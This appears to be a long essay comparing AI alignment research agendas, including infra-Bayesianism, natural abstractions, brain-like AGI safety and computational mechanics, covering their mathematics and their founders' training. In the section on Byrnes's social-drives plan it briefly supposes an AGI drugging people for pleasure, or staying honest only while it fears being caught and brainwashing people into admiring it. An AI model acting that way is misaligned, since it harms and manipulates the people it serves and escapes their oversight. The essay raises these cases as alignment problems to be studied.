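Work in 2026 has turned to computation. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* studies a simpler setting in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options and must learn the credal set behind them. The paper contrasts this with related research in which the learner knows the set in advance. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* applies the worst-case rule to reinforcement learning agents in a finite setting. The paper claims an advantage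 in the worst case, which is what the rule optimises, but not on average.

### How far infra-Bayesianism departs from agent foundations

The founding post of 2020 has a departure score of 1, for belief, where sets of distributions with an added reward term replace the single distribution. It keeps the idealised agent, because it analyses what a reasoner with limited hypotheses could guarantee and doesn't describe any existing system. It also keeps the utility function, which it assumes to be bounded. It keeps the fourth commitment because the agent learns as it acts, and no outside training process shapes what the agent wants. It keeps the fifth because the post and its sequels consist of definitions and proofs, and the agents built on them came years later.

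Infra-Bayesianism scores only 1, even though it replaces expected utility with the worst case, because the five commitments cover utility and belief but not the rule that combines them. Counting that rule as part of the commitment to utility would raise the score to 2, which would still place the theory close to MIRI's programme.

### Institution or mathematics

The two agendas have scores of 0 and 1, and either MIRI or mathematics might explain why they are so similar. Their treatment of one puzzle, counterfactual mugging, is informative. In this puzzle, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $1 million, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay gains $499,950 on average, but once the coin has landed heads, paying seems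 to be a pure loss.

Kosoy told AXRP that an agent following classical decision theory refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, and that infra-Bayesianism deals with this kind of problem formally. Garrabrant approaches the puzzle through his definition of observation. An agent observes an event if its choice can't affect whether the event happens and, when the event doesn't happen, makes no difference to anything the agent cares about. In counterfactual mugging, the agent's choice does matter if the coin lands tails, so the agent doesn't observe heads in this sense and can't safely act as if tails were impossible.

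This puzzle came from LessWrong, and nothing in a mathematics degree would have led two people to it. MIRI's researchers used such problems to test decision theories. Both agendas also take up embedded agency and refer back to logical induction. The researchers behind them knew each other's work too. Kosoy asked Garrabrant questions at his 2021 talk, Garrabrant thanked Appel in his paper for discussion and feedback, and Appel and Kosoy invited readers of their first post to study it together on a chat server called MIRIxDiscord.

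The two agendas share little mathematics. Garrabrant works with finite sets and starts from Pearl's work on causality, while Kosoy and Appel work with convex sets of measures and start from imprecise probability. If shared training were the main cause of the agendas' similarities, we would expect more overlap in the mathematics. Training may explain why both agendas begin with a new definition and then prove theorems, but people at MIRI wrote that way whatever they had studied.

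MIRI is therefore the better explanation for the problems that the two agendas share and for how much of agent foundations they keep. It may not have formed its researchers' views, however, because people who already cared about these problems had good reason to join it. The two cases also do not rule out an influence from mathematics. The singular learning theory agenda can help test for one, because its founders include a pure mathematician from outside MIRI.

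## Natural abstractions: a founder with broad training and no doctorate

John Wentworth began the natural abstractions agenda without a post at MIRI or at a university. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (Wentworth, 2021), he describes himself as self-employed, living on grants and publishing most of his work on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Garrabrant also published on these forums, but he had a job at MIRI. Wentworth has no doctorate, so if advanced training in one field steers a founder towards one set of ideas, that influence should be missing in his case.

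### An undergraduate degree and a long reading list

Wentworth attended Harvey Mudd College, a science and engineering college. He argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) that physicists are unusually good at finding a way into the hard problems of alignment, and adds that he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He doesn't name the subject of his degree there or in *Study Guide* (Wentworth, 2021), his advice to students who want to do similar research, so the field of his formal training is unconfirmed.

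Wentworth's reading is much better documented. He says the guide largely reflects his own path, and its first principle is breadth over depth. He argues that if a field's usual tools could solve a problem, people would already understand it, so a researcher needs many tools from other fields but only has to know each well enough to recognise where it might apply. He sat in on half a dozen courses at places where he had no affiliation. He suggests keeping 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and trying every new tool on one of them.

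One of the books he recommends most strongly is *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, which he read from cover to cover. He recommends Judea Pearl on causality and, for biology, Uri Alon's *Design Principles of Biological Circuits*, which describes the surprisingly understandable designs of evolved cells. The guide also covers information theory, chaos, control theory and the market models of graduate economics. It includes the Sequences, the essays by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky that shaped LessWrong.

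This list doesn't fit any of the academic fields in the comparison. Wentworth tells students to skip the core courses in analysis, abstract algebra and topology, which a pure mathematician would be unlikely to advise. He thinks his biggest mistake in choosing undergraduate courses was probably not taking statistical mechanics (the physics of systems with very many particles), which physics students usually take. He treats machine learning and algorithms as two subjects among many. One reader commented that the guide was close to a recipe for a home-made doctorate.

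### Bacteria, markets and a missing utility function

In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth traces his research to two puzzles, one of which concerned the bacterium *E. coli*. Biologists say that it collects information, keeps a model of its surroundings and makes decisions. The bacteria soon gather around a sugar cube dropped into their tray, even though each cell can measure the sugar only very roughly. Molecules on the cell's surface pick up phosphate groups when they detect sugar, and the number of groups drifts back to a baseline if the sugar level stays constant. The number therefore tracks whether the sugar level is rising or falling. The cell keeps swimming when the level is rising, and stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction when it is falling.

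The biologists' mathematical models contain only reactions like these, with no term for a goal or a belief. Wentworth wanted a way to work out a cell's goals and beliefs from its reactions. He sees the same gap in neural networks, which people describe as having goals although they can inspect only an enormous collection of numbers.

The other puzzle concerned financial markets. According to the efficient market hypothesis, investors can't reliably extract money from them. The coherence theorems seem to imply that a system nobody can exploit must maximise a utility function, so Wentworth asked what a market's utility function was. He found that economists had already shown that markets generally don't have one. They call this the non-existence of a representative agent, because no single imaginary trader's choices would all match the market's.

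The reason is path dependence. In Wentworth's example, the traders in a market together hold 100 shares of Apple and 100 of Google, and later hold 150 of each. The rate at which they will then swap one for the other can depend on the trades they made in between, because those trades determine which of them are rich.

He didn't give numbers, but it's easy to construct an example. Suppose a market consists of Ann and Bob, who together own 150 shares of Apple and 150 of Google. Ann always keeps three quarters of her wealth in Apple and the rest in Google, while Bob does the reverse. If they are equally rich, half of the market's wealth is in each company, and one Apple share trades for one Google share. If Ann has five sixths of the wealth, two thirds of the total is in Apple, and one Apple share trades for two Google shares. The market's total holdings are the same in both cases, so a utility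 function that depended only on them would have to give the same rate of exchange, and it can't describe both markets.

### A committee in place of a utility function

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019), published two years before the agenda's founding text, proposed an alternative to the utility function. Wentworth considered an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, pepperoni or mushroom, and so never makes circular trades. He showed that a committee can represent any such preferences if each member has a utility function and every change needs unanimous consent. He suggested that people might also work this way, with competing parts that negotiate over what to do.

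Nate Soares, who co-wrote MIRI's 2014 agenda, persuaded Wentworth that the argument was wrong. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (Soares, 2023), Soares agrees that being impossible to exploit isn't enough to give a system a utility function. The system must also not pass up free money, and Soares argues that a committee with vetoes does pass it up.

Wentworth set out the correction with his collaborator David Lorell in *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023). They imagine that they share a pizza and that either can veto a change of topping:

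| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John refuses, and if they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David refuses. They can do better by signing a contract in advance. John agrees to accept some moves from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees to accept some moves from anchovy to pepperoni. They choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. As a result, they have pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both prefer.

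Wentworth and Lorell argue that members of a committee will keep making such contracts until no more gains are available, and that the committee will then act as a single utility maximiser. The earlier model failed because its traders could exchange goods but not make contracts. But the new argument assumes that the members expect the same offers, and Wentworth and Lorell present it as an outline rather than a general proof. They recognise that most economists deny that real markets have a representative agent. They answer that somebody could then make money by arranging the missing contracts, which is plausible only if the contracts are cheap to write and enforce.

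### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The agenda's founding text appeared in April 2021. Jenner, Lang and Chan discussed their long review, *Natural Abstractions*, with Wentworth and showed him a draft. The review divides the agenda into two claims. The universality hypothesis is that many minds and machines learn similar abstractions, meaning summaries that leave out most of the detail. The redundant information hypothesis is that these summaries consist of information that one could recover from many different parts of a system.

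A rotating gear illustrates both claims. One can work out its speed of rotation from any small patch, by averaging the motion of the atoms there and measuring the distance to the axis, but one can't recover the motion of a single atom from a distant patch. Anybody who deals with gears will therefore track the speed of rotation and ignore the atoms. Wentworth also expects the useful abstractions to be fairly distinct. Speed and temperature are both natural, but an arbitrary mixture of the two is not, even though it could also be recovered from any patch.

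If the hypothesis is true, AI systems will probably have concepts that people can recognise, and it will be easier to find those concepts in a network and direct the system towards them. In the best case, human values would also be natural abstractions. If the hypothesis is false, researchers may have to make AI systems use human concepts.

### What survives over a distance

The telephone theorem is an early result about which information lasts. It takes its name from the children's game in which a message passes along a line of whisperers. Suppose a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, passes along a line where each relay flips it one time in ten. The chance that it is still correct after n relays is

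P(correct) = (1 + 0.8ⁿ) / 2

This is 90% after one relay, about 66% after five and 55% after ten. Eventually the listener learns nothing from the received bit, unless every relay copies it perfectly, in which case it is still fully known at the end of the line.

The theorem extends this to any chain in which each link depends only on the one before. The amount of information about the start can't rise along the chain or fall below zero, so it must level off. Far enough along, each link passes on almost all the information that remains. Wentworth concluded that one could search for abstractions by looking for quantities that stay equal across distant parts of a system, which is easier than calculating with the full probability distribution.

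His next definition doesn't require the variables to form a chain. One starts with the values of many variables, discards a single value, draws a new one at random given all the others, and repeats this for different variables. Only information that was present in more than one variable can survive. Statisticians call this Gibbs sampling.

Wentworth also wanted to know what a system looks like given its summary. The Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem in statistics concerns data that a few numbers can summarise, no matter how much data there is. For example, someone estimating a coin's bias from 1,000 flips needs only the number of heads. Under certain conditions, such data must follow one of the exponential families, a group of distributions that includes the bell curve. Wentworth generalised the theorem from independent data to networks in which each variable interacts with only a few others.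 He hoped to use it to show that natural abstractions lead to maximum entropy distributions, which assume as little as possible beyond a few known averages. The proof failed, and he told Jenner and colleagues that he thought there was an 80% chance that the statement itself was false.

### Natural latents and a biased coin

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the agenda its clearest mathematical form. Two models can make exactly the same predictions yet work quite differently inside, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Wentworth and Lorell start from this problem and ask when a concept in one model must also be available in the other.

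A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain what it observes. For two observations X₁ and X₂, a latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Once somebody knows Λ, neither observation helps to predict the other.
- Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε. Either observation is enough to work out Λ. H is the uncertainty that remains, measured in bits, and ε is a small permitted error.

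For example, a coin might land heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with both possibilities equally likely. The bias meets the first condition exactly. Someone who doesn't know the bias raises their estimate of the chance of heads on the second flip from 50% to 82% after seeing heads on the first. Someone who knows the coin favours heads estimates 90% both before and after seeing the first flip.

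The second condition depends on how one groups the flips. Uncertainty about the bias starts at one bit and is still 0.47 bits after a single flip, so the bias is not a natural latent over single flips. After a batch of ten, it averages only about 0.003 bits. With eight heads and two tails, for instance, the odds that the coin favours heads are 531,441 to 1. The bias is therefore very nearly a natural latent over two batches of ten.

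Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The median of a batch shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Both batches will usually have the same median, so it is almost redundant. But it doesn't mediate, because coins with a 60% and a 90% bias toward heads would both give mostly heads, and the first batch helps to tell them apart. Their central theorem is that any latent which mediates also determines any latent which is redundant. Here, anyone who knows the bias can predict the median almost with certainty, unless the bias is close to one half.

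The theorem leads to a result about translation between two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about the two batches. Each has a latent that fully explains the connection between the batches. If Alice's latent is natural, it must be a function of Bob's, whatever his is. No weaker condition guarantees this. Bob could use the whole first batch as his latent, since knowing the first batch leaves nothing more to learn from it about the second. Alice's latent must then be recoverable from the first batch alone. Bob could also use the second batch, so her latent must be recoverable from either batch alone, which is the redundancy condition.

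### Objections to the theory

The strength of these theorems depends on how well they describe real concepts. Jenner and colleagues objected that the telephone theorem applies only at infinite distance. A gear's speed matters to somebody a few feet away, but noise wipes out that information before it reaches another galaxy, so by the theorem's standard the speed isn't an abstraction. Soares wanted to apply the resampling version to ordinary things such as windows, and similarly complained that it needed infinitely many variables. The 2025 theorems largely answer this objection because they work for as few as two observations, and the errors in the conditions bound the error in the conclusion.

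Another objection still stands, which is that information theory measures whether one variable determines another, but not how hard it is to calculate one from the other. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a code that is easy to apply and practically impossible to reverse. The coded message contains all the information in the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. Similarly, Alice may know that her concept is a function of Bob's without being able to find that function, which is what people need to find if they want to read an AI system's concepts.

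The definitions also depend on how one divides up the world. Jenner and colleagues describe two particles that are always on the same side of a point, so the position of either reveals the side. A physicist could instead describe them by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and the redundancy would disappear. The coin has the same problem on a smaller scale, because its bias is natural over batches of flips but not single flips. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on a division. Garrabrant had raised the same objection to Pearl's method.

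None of the theorems Jenner and colleagues reviewed showed that different minds learn the same abstractions, that natural abstractions are distinct from one another, or that they are small compared with the systems they summarise. They disagreed with Wentworth, who had once called the last of these claims "basically proven". They also worried that no major test had taken place almost two years after he announced a project to test the hypothesis. In 2022, Wentworth acknowledged that moving from theory to practice was taking somewhat longer than he had expected, but he wasn't very concerned.

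Most of the evidence so far comes from other people's experiments. Wentworth and Lorell cite successful attempts to merge separately trained networks, and 2024 work by Huh and colleagues suggesting that modern networks largely converge on similar internal representations. They also point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, and so must already have picked out most of the likely meanings. Jenner and colleagues found the evidence from networks more mixed. They cite Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, who found in 2023 that networks with the same design, trained on the same data in the same order, learned different representations of some mathematical tasks. Convergence therefore seems common but not guaranteed, and the theorems don't yet predict where it will fail.

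### What the agenda owes to other fields

Wentworth drew on an unusually wide range of older work:

| Older work | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| Information theory | Measures of shared information and remaining uncertainty |
| Chaos theory | A reason why most details stop mattering at a distance |
| Statistical mechanics and maximum entropy | Temperature as a model of a good summary, and the hoped-for form of the distributions |
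| Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem | A link between short summaries and exponential families |
| Causal graphs | The notation of the proofs, and a way to say which variables separate others |
| Systems biology | The puzzle about *E. coli* |
| Economics | The puzzle about markets |

Temperature is the clearest physical example. In a gas at equilibrium, two well-separated regions have the same temperature, and once that temperature is known, the detailed state of one region gives no further information about the other. Temperature therefore meets both conditions for a natural latent.

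Not all of these debts count as outside ancestors. Wentworth's questions came from biology and economics, but none of the definitions or theorems in the natural abstractions agenda did. He proved the telephone theorem and generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois only after the founding text, and natural latents came later still. The founding idea, that only a small part of the information about a system matters far away, owes most to information theory and to chaos, which he calls "quite central" to his work on abstraction.

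### How far natural abstractions depart from agent foundations

The agenda has a departure score of 2. It gets one point for its object of study, because the hypothesis is about the structure of the world and the concepts of existing minds and networks. Wentworth keeps the concept of an ideal agent, which he described to AXRP as the limit that real agents approach. But he said researchers should study real agents to find out what the ideal is, and correct the mathematics when it doesn't fit them. The agenda gets the other point for its order of theory and experiment, because he presented the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim and developed the theory to make tests possible, although the theory has taken up most of the effort.

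The agenda keeps probability distributions, and its founding text doesn't replace the utility function. Wentworth's 2019 proposal to model an agent as a committee would have counted as replacing it, but that proposal belongs to an earlier project, and he has since withdrawn the argument for it.

He also keeps the fourth commitment, that theorists can set aside the training process, but only barely. Alongside natural abstractions, he proposed searching for selection theorems, which would show that any system under a certain kind of pressure, such as natural selection or the training of a network, develops a certain property. For example, living things are consistently modular, and some networks seem to be too, so there may be a general reason why selection produces separate parts. Wentworth regards the coherence theorems as an early attempt at such a result. Counting selection theorems as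 part of the agenda would raise the score to 3.

### Physicist, generalist or rationalist

Whether the fields behind the agenda match Wentworth's training depends on how one describes him. If he counts as a physicist, chaos theory matches, as do statistical mechanics and maximum entropy if one includes the later work. But he never took the course in statistical mechanics, and he recommends learning probability from Jaynes's book, so even then his own reading would explain more of the match than a physics degree would.

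If he counts as a generalist, his background matches whichever of these subjects is chosen as the ancestor, because he had studied them all, so the match is worthless as a test. He may also have studied some subjects because he already wanted them for his research. He says in the guide that he learned most of the material on the list because it was relevant to a problem that interested him.

Counting him as a member of the rationalist community does not produce a matching ancestor, because the community is not an academic field and the mathematics came from elsewhere. The community does help explain where he started. He approached markets through the coherence theorems, recommends the Sequences, and changed his mind about utility after arguing with a MIRI researcher. It may also explain why his score is close to those of the two agendas developed with MIRI's support, even though he worked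 independently.

None of these descriptions satisfies the rule for formal training, because the subject of his degree is unconfirmed. Natural abstractions, like infra-Bayesianism, can therefore count only in the comparison of departure scores.

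## Two agendas led by physicists: brain-like AGI safety and computational mechanics

Steven Byrnes and Paul Riechers both have doctorates in physics, but only Riechers built his agenda on the physics he had studied. Byrnes based brain-like AGI safety on neuroscience, which he took up years after his doctorate. Riechers started the computational mechanics agenda with the neuroscientist Adam Shai, and its mathematics comes from the branch of physics in which Riechers did his doctoral research.

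### How Byrnes came to neuroscience

On his LessWrong profile, Byrnes calls himself a physicist by training. He studied physics and mathematics at Harvard, then spent five years on a doctorate at Berkeley, working on solar cells, laser physics and physical chemistry. After a postdoc at Harvard in thermodynamics and optics, he worked for six years at Draper, a nonprofit laboratory near Boston, on projects ranging from atomic clocks to satellites.

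Byrnes recalls in *My AGI safety research* (2025) that he was writing about the subject as a hobby in 2019. It became his full-time work in March 2021. In *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment* (2025), Shapira introduced him as having spent the past five years on neuroscience. He would therefore have started on neuroscience in about 2020, while he was still employed as a physicist and some two years before his founding text.

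### A brain in two parts

In his 15-post series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes asks how people could safely use an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns and thinks on the same principles as a human brain. The series dates from 2022, and he revised it in January 2026.

The third post, *Two subsystems*, divides the brain according to whether a part learns from scratch. Byrnes puts more than 90% of the brain's volume, including the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum, in the learning subsystem. He thinks these parts produce useless outputs early in life and become useful only through experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem, which contains circuits that evolution set up, such as those that cause goosebumps in the cold. In the second post, *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he calls the learning-from-scratch hypothesis central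 to his view of how the brain works.

His account of vision in mice shows why a brain might need both. A dark, expanding shape overhead often means a bird is diving, and mice have a brainstem circuit that makes them run. Byrnes argues that genes could not have connected this reaction to the visual cortex. The cortex learns from scratch, so it isn't fixed in advance which of its neurons, if any, will respond to such a shape. The steering subsystem therefore needs its own visual processor, the superior colliculus. Byrnes thinks that each of the brain's duplicate sensory systems does something the other can't, whereas David Linden's *The Accidental Mind* cites the duplication as an example of clumsy evolutionary design.

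The steering subsystem also trains the learning subsystem, partly by sending it rewards. Byrnes suggests that squirrels and people have roughly similar learning algorithms but different rewards. In his deliberately oversimplified example, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while a person's brainstem rewards high social status. Similarly, the same machine learning algorithm can become good at chess or at Go, depending on what its programmers reward.

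### Planning with learned values

Byrnes summarises the result in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*. He expects brain-like AGI to have much in common with actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. In this kind of algorithm, a model predicts what would follow from a plan, an "actor" proposes plans, and a "critic" estimates how much reward each would bring. The critic learns by comparing its estimates with what happens. A simple textbook version of the rule is

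new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

where α sets the speed of learning. Suppose that eating cake brings a reward of 10, that the plan to buy a cake starts with a value of 0, and that α is one half. The value of the plan rises to 5 after the first cake, 7.5 after the second and 8.75 after the third. By then the algorithm favours buying a cake well before any reward arrives. Byrnes's own version is more elaborate, with a critic that estimates several quantities at once.

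He distinguishes innate drives, which make up the reward function, from explicit goals such as getting out of debt. The steering subsystem contains no concept of debt, because people learn such concepts during their lives and store them in the learning subsystem. Similarly, a programmer could write the reward function, but the system's goals would come from both that function and whatever the system had learned.

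Byrnes sorts the possible drives of an AGI into three groups. The first contains drives it would need to become intelligent, probably including curiosity, at least early in training. The second contains drives that are normal in people but not needed for intelligence, such as the instincts behind sympathy and guilt. His evidence is that some sociopaths lack the usual social instincts and still understand the world well. The third contains drives unlike anything in an animal, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. He expects developers to include the first and third groups by default and leave out the social instincts, which could produce a system that thinks like a person without caring about people. They would leave these instincts out partly because nobody knows exactly how they work.

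### The neuroscience he cites and the objections to it

Byrnes cites Cisek (2019) on the evolution of the vertebrate brain, and Morton and Johnson (1991) on a mechanism that draws newborns' attention to faces. He says his division isn't original, and that Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George, who both study the brain to build AI, give similar accounts. But Hawkins denies that AGI could cause a catastrophic accident, so the division alone did not lead Byrnes to worry about AI. Byrnes says the main danger he works on hasn't changed since he was a hobby blogger.

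Neuroscientists might object that the two subsystems look like a new version of the triune brain. Paul MacLean devised this theory, and Carl Sagan helped to popularise it. It held that evolution had added a limbic system and then a neocortex to an original "lizard brain". Byrnes agrees that the theory is wrong and that his own resembles it, but he argues that his doesn't share its mistakes. The earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three layers, which contradicts MacLean's sequence but is consistent with two subsystems that evolved together. Fruit flies seem to have a similar arrangement, in which smells reach both a structure that learns and another called the lateral horn.

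This answers the objection about evolution, but it doesn't show that 90% of the brain learns from scratch. As support, Byrnes cites the relative size of the telencephalon, which mostly overlaps with the cortex and the other parts he thinks learn from scratch. It makes up 87% of the brain in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. These figures are consistent with the idea that flexible behaviour requires a large learning subsystem, but they don't measure how much structure those regions have at birth.

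On Byrnes's definition, a part of the brain can learn from scratch even if its wiring plan and learning rules are innate. Similarly, some image-recognition networks start with random weights but are designed to look for local patterns anywhere in a picture. The definition makes his hypothesis easier to defend but less informative, since it excludes little more than innate knowledge of particular things. In *Big picture of motivation*, the sixth post, he says he is describing what he currently believes rather than a consensus among neuroscientists.

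Some people with more background in the subject think well of the theory. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* calls it a "remarkable synthesis". Its author had proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specific cost functions to train different parts of the cortex, so he was already sympathetic to the idea.

Machine learning researchers object, more practically, that today's leading systems are large language models and not brain-like agents. Byrnes gave two answers in December 2025. The first was that nobody knows what form AGI will take, and that far fewer people are preparing for the brain-like form. The second was a guess that language models will stop improving before they reach AGI as he defines it, though he admitted that they had not stopped yet. The first answer is stronger because it doesn't depend on that guess.

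### From human instincts to a reward function

Byrnes spent much of the time before 2025 studying how human social instincts might work, then turned to using them in an AGI. He has two plans, and thinks both have severe problems. In the first, programmers would try to shape the system's desires directly, for example by making it want to obey the law. In the second, they would give it a reward function modelled on the instincts that lead some people to be wise and kind.

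He develops the second plan in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026). A drive he calls Sympathy Reward makes a person feel good when a friend feels good. An AGI with only this drive might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, because that would produce a lot of pleasure. People also have Approval Reward, which comes from being liked or admired. In his account, it leads them to take pride in honesty and to respect what others want, and he hopes it would restrain an AGI in the same way.

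The main difficulty is that an AGI would be far more powerful than the people whose approval it sought. Byrnes presents this as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that people often stay honest because they can imagine getting caught, which an extremely capable system would have no reason to fear. It might even brainwash people into admiring it. The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, whom nobody can brainwash. This kind of pride concerns how one acts rather than what one brings about in the world. The pessimist answers that people without real social contact or with unchecked power tend to start behaving badly.

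After going back and forth for a long time, Byrnes tentatively favours building a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" and letting it work out what to do next. Nobody has built brain-like AGI, so he can't test his ideas on it.

### The ancestors and score of brain-like AGI safety

Brain-like AGI safety takes its two subsystems from neuroscience and its model of planning from reinforcement learning. Byrnes trained in physics, so both fields are outside his training.

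The founding series has a departure score of 4. It gets one point for replacing the ideal agent with a particular kind of learning system, and one for replacing the utility function with a reward function and the desires the system learns from it. It gets two more for dropping the idea that theorists can set training aside. Byrnes regards the choice of reward function as people's most important way to influence such a system, so the whole theory concerns how the system learns.

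The series keeps the other two commitments. Byrnes describes the cortex as building a predictive model and doesn't propose a replacement for probability. He also wants a theory ready before anyone builds the system, much as MIRI did in 2014. But he relies heavily on other people's brain experiments, so a reader who counts this as putting experiment first could give the series a 5.

### How computational mechanics reached neural networks

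Riechers has a doctorate in theoretical physics and a master's degree in electrical and computer engineering, both from the University of California, Davis, according to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. He said in *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (Filan, 2024) that he did his doctorate in the group of James Crutchfield, the leading figure in computational mechanics.

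Shai has a doctorate from Caltech. His biography at MATS doesn't name the subject, but it describes more than a decade of research in experimental and computational neuroscience, so his training counts here as neuroscience. He told Mahalingam (2025), in *A conversation with Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, co-founders of Simplex*, that he trained rats during his postdoctoral work.

Riechers describes computational mechanics as a theory of how to predict the future as well as possible, which grew out of chaos theory and information theory, mostly within physics. The theory seems a natural fit for language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). But Riechers had dismissed neural networks as "unprincipled" when Crutchfield's group discussed them in about 2016.

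He changed his mind after Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel contacted him unexpectedly, claiming that computational mechanics was the answer to AI safety. Riechers explained that it wasn't, because the theory is about systems that change over time, while a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes information through its layers in one direction. As they kept talking, he realised that he could study how the network's internal state changes from one token to the next.

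Shai had come across the theory about eight years earlier and often talked about it with colleagues, but he had never found a use for it and doubted that it applied to transformers. He was running experiments on rats when ChatGPT appeared, and its abilities contradicted his beliefs about what intelligent behaviour requires. He contacted Sarah Marzen, who had worked on computational mechanics with Crutchfield, and the four of them began to work together. Riechers and Shai founded their research organisation, Simplex, in 2024.

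### Hidden states and belief states

A hidden Markov process moves between states that an observer can't see and produces a visible symbol at each move. The founding text, *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of a process that repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. An observer who starts watching partway through doesn't know which step comes next, but can work out the probability of each from the symbols. These probabilities are the observer's belief state.

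| Symbols seen | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random bit is next | Chance that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The rule for updating a belief state η after seeing a symbol x is

η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**)

T(x) is a table of the chances of moving from each state to each other state while producing x. The bold **1** is a column of ones, which adds up the results so that the new probabilities total one. This is Bayes' rule applied to something whose state changes between observations.

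The last two rows of the table give the same forecast for the next symbol but represent different beliefs. Suppose the next symbol is 0 in both cases. An observer who has now seen 1, 0, 0 knows that a 1 follows, while one who has seen 0, 1, 0 knows that a 0 follows. An observer who had kept only the forecast for the next symbol could not tell these cases apart, so predicting well at each step requires keeping information about the more distant future.

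In 1989, Crutchfield and Karl Young turned this idea into a general construction, the epsilon-machine. It treats two histories as the same if they imply the same probabilities for the entire future. Each group of equivalent histories is a causal state, and the machine consists of these states and the transitions between them. The example has three causal states, one for each position in the cycle. The epsilon-machine is the smallest machine that predicts a process as well as possible, though a smaller one can sometimes generate the process.

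Riechers illustrates the difference with a fox and a mouse. The mouse may follow a simple rule, but the fox has to infer from what it has seen where the mouse is in that rule, which can be much harder. He therefore thinks that the full set of belief states, including those an observer passes through while still uncertain, is more useful than the epsilon-machine for studying networks.

### The 2024 experiment

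For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues used Mess3, a process with three hidden states that produces the letters A, B and C. According to their table of probabilities, the process stays in the same state 90% of the time and moves to each of the others 5% of the time. Each state has its own letter. When the process arrives in a state, it produces that state's letter 85% of the time and each of the other two 7.5% of the time.

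An observer who starts with no information and sees an A gives state A a probability of 85%. A second A raises this to 97%. If a B follows the first A instead, the probabilities are about 36% for state A, 59% for state B and 5% for state C. One can plot each belief as a point in a triangle, where the corners mean certainty about one state and the centre means complete ignorance. Each letter changes the belief by its own fixed rule, and applying the three rules repeatedly produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself.

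The researchers trained a small transformer to predict the next letter. They did not give it the hidden states. The network had four layers and kept a running list of 64 numbers, the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Shai and colleagues then looked for the triangle inside this list with ordinary linear regression:

b ≈ W a + c

Here a is the list of 64 activations after some sequence of letters, and b is the list of three probabilities an ideal observer would hold after the same sequence. The regression finds the weights W and constants c that minimize the squared errors. If the network does not contain the beliefs in this simple form, no choice of weights will fit well.

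The fractal in the final layer fit very closely, with a mean squared error of 0.0004, or a typical miss of about 0.02 on a probability scale from 0 to 1. It became clearer during training, so it was not simply a product of the network's design. It also appeared when the researchers fitted the regression's weights on 20% of the data and tested them on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each sequence had the wrong one, the regression put all the points near the centre, which shows that it doesn't produce a fractal from just any set of activations.

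The picture is striking, but Mess3 can't settle the most important question, which is whether a network keeps track of anything beyond the next letter. One can calculate an observer's beliefs about Mess3's state directly from the probabilities of the next letter. The chance that the next letter is A is about 0.114 + 0.659 × P(state A), so either number gives the other. A network trained to output these probabilities would have to carry much the same information even if it kept track of nothing beyond the next letter.

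A harder test used a process that produces two random bits and then their XOR, which shows whether they differ. An ideal observer of this process has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit. The researchers compared the distances between these states in the network's activations with the distances between the beliefs themselves and between their next-bit forecasts. The distances between beliefs explained 95% of the variation in the activation distances, while those between forecasts explained only 31%. This is much better evidence that the network retains information about the future beyond the next bit, although the researchers found the pattern only when they combined the activations from all the layers.

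### What small synthetic data can show

Because Shai and colleagues used artificial data, they knew exactly what hidden process generated it and could calculate the right beliefs in advance, then check for them. Nobody can do this for English text, because the hidden process that generates it is unknown.

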